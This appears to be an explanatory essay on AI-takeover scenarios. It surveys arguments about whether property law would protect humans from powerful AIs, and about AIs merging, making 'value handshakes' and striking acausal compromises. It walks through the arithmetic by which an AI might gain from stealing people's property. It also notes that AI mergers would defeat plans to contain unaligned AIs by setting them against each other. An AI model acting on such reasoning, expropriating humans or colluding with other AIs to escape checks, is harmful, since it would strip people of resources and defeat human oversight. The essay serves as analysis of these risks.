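Some people may have no AI that represents them. Hanson argued that they should care more about law than about the AIs' values. *Prefer Law To Values* describes students who wanted future robots to be weak and easy to kill, and experts who wanted them to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were missing something, because people choosing a country to live in look more for opportunity and safety than for residents with the right values, and he judged robots by the same standard. *Seek Peace, Not Values* argues that modest savings could keep many of our descendants alive among much richer neighbours, as long as property rights were secure. The neighbours might outbid them for homes with a sea view, but this would be less likely if the neighbours had different values and preferred mountains.

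Dai replied in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that merged AIs would need no such laws. Dai also objected that even if many humans lived on in comfortable retirement, most of what the universe could have contained would still be lost.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, whose writer first found Hanson's idea unlikely and later accepted part of it, argues that a powerful AI would seem to gain by stealing a person's property whenever its value to the AI, after the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything the person would produce with it. Suppose the property is worth 100 to an AI, its owner would produce 1, and stealing it costs 10. The AI gains by stealing unless other AIs would punish it heavily enough to make up the difference. They might if they relied on the same property rights and feared being robbed next. If the AIs have all merged, no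 others are left to punish the theft.

Hanson's argument is therefore stronger if AIs trade or keep borders, since they would then need some rules about property and contracts. But those rules might protect only the AIs. European powers made treaties with each other and with Native American nations, and they broke many of their treaties with Native American nations when those nations were too weak to enforce them.

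AISafety.info's *What is a "value handshake"?* suggests that humanity could end up in an acceptable position if several AIs on Earth merge and at least one of them is aligned with humans. It also warns that mergers would defeat any plan to keep unaligned AIs in check by setting them against each other.

A small share could be enough for many human purposes. Suppose AIs from Earth merge and then settle 100,000 galaxies, the low end of the range that Hanson and colleagues estimated for one civilisation. An AI with humane values and 1% of the total strength would get 1,000 galaxies if odds were proportional to strength. Under the square rule, it would get about ten if it faced all the others at once. Either would support an enormous number of people in comfort, but someone who thought every galaxy should hold as many happy lives as possible would consider both a near-total loss.

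Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* also suggests that a single power-holder with the correct values might do a disproportionate amount of good. It cautions that its modelling assumes power-holders differ as much as two people chosen at random, while a small group that seized power together would probably be much more alike. Ten AIs from one laboratory might likewise have nearly the same values.

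### Compromise without contact

Alexander extended the idea of a merger to superintelligences in separate universes, which would predict each other's terms and adopt one average set of values. In Alexander's example, an AI that wants paperclips spares a young civilisation in its own universe, and in return an AI that wants to protect sentient beings turns an uninhabited star in another universe into paperclips. Each gives up little to do something the other values. In Oesterheld's version of a shared compromise, agents who reason in similar ways can treat their own decision to cooperate as evidence that the others will do the same, so civilisations do not need to simulate each other in detail.

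Alexander thought the members might count weak superintelligences more heavily than their power alone would justify. His argument relies on a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor flips a coin and asks you for $5 if it lands heads. If it had landed tails, the predictor would have given you $1 million, but only if you were the kind of person who pays after heads. Someone choosing a policy before the flip would choose to pay. A strong superintelligence might likewise help weak ones because it could have been weak itself.

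The argument works better for some goals than for others. Suppose two AIs do not yet know which will have 99% of the power and which 1%. If each values every unit of matter equally, it gains nothing by agreeing to equal shares, because it expects half the matter whether they divide it equally or by power. If each AI's utility is the square root of its share, agreeing to equal shares instead of dividing by power raises its expected utility from 0.55 to 0.71. But when two AIs actually meet in space, the stronger one already knows that it is stronger. It would honour such an agreement only if it followed a decision theory under which it would pay in the puzzle.

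Alexander concluded that the shared values would be the moral law as utilitarians understand it, and that they would include concern for ordinary mortals, partly because many of the pact's members would have had altruistic creators. Issawiki questions this. If most civilisations make mistakes when they give their AIs values, the average will include those mistakes and may look alien to us. It is also unclear whose values to count. Counting every individual would reward those who made the most copies of themselves. If the pact instead counted each universe's leading superintelligence, its members would have to decide how to treat goals that could never have won in any universe, such as leaving resources unused.

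In *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a short story by Alexander, a new superintelligence spends its first milliseconds negotiating its surrender to an older one it has never detected. It reasons that only one superintelligence can be the oldest, so it probably is not the oldest itself. An AI expanding from a young galaxy could reason the same way about neighbours it has not met, and prepare to merge on terms they would probably accept.

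When two AIs physically meet, they can replace much of this guesswork by inspecting each other. They can also fight, so the terms of a compromise reflect military strength. AIs that can never reach each other can't fight. If they fail to cooperate, each keeps its own region, and they gain from a compromise only if they care about what happens in places they will never visit. If the paperclip AI values paperclips everywhere, it could have a reason to cooperate with AIs beyond its reach, but it could never confirm that they had done their part.
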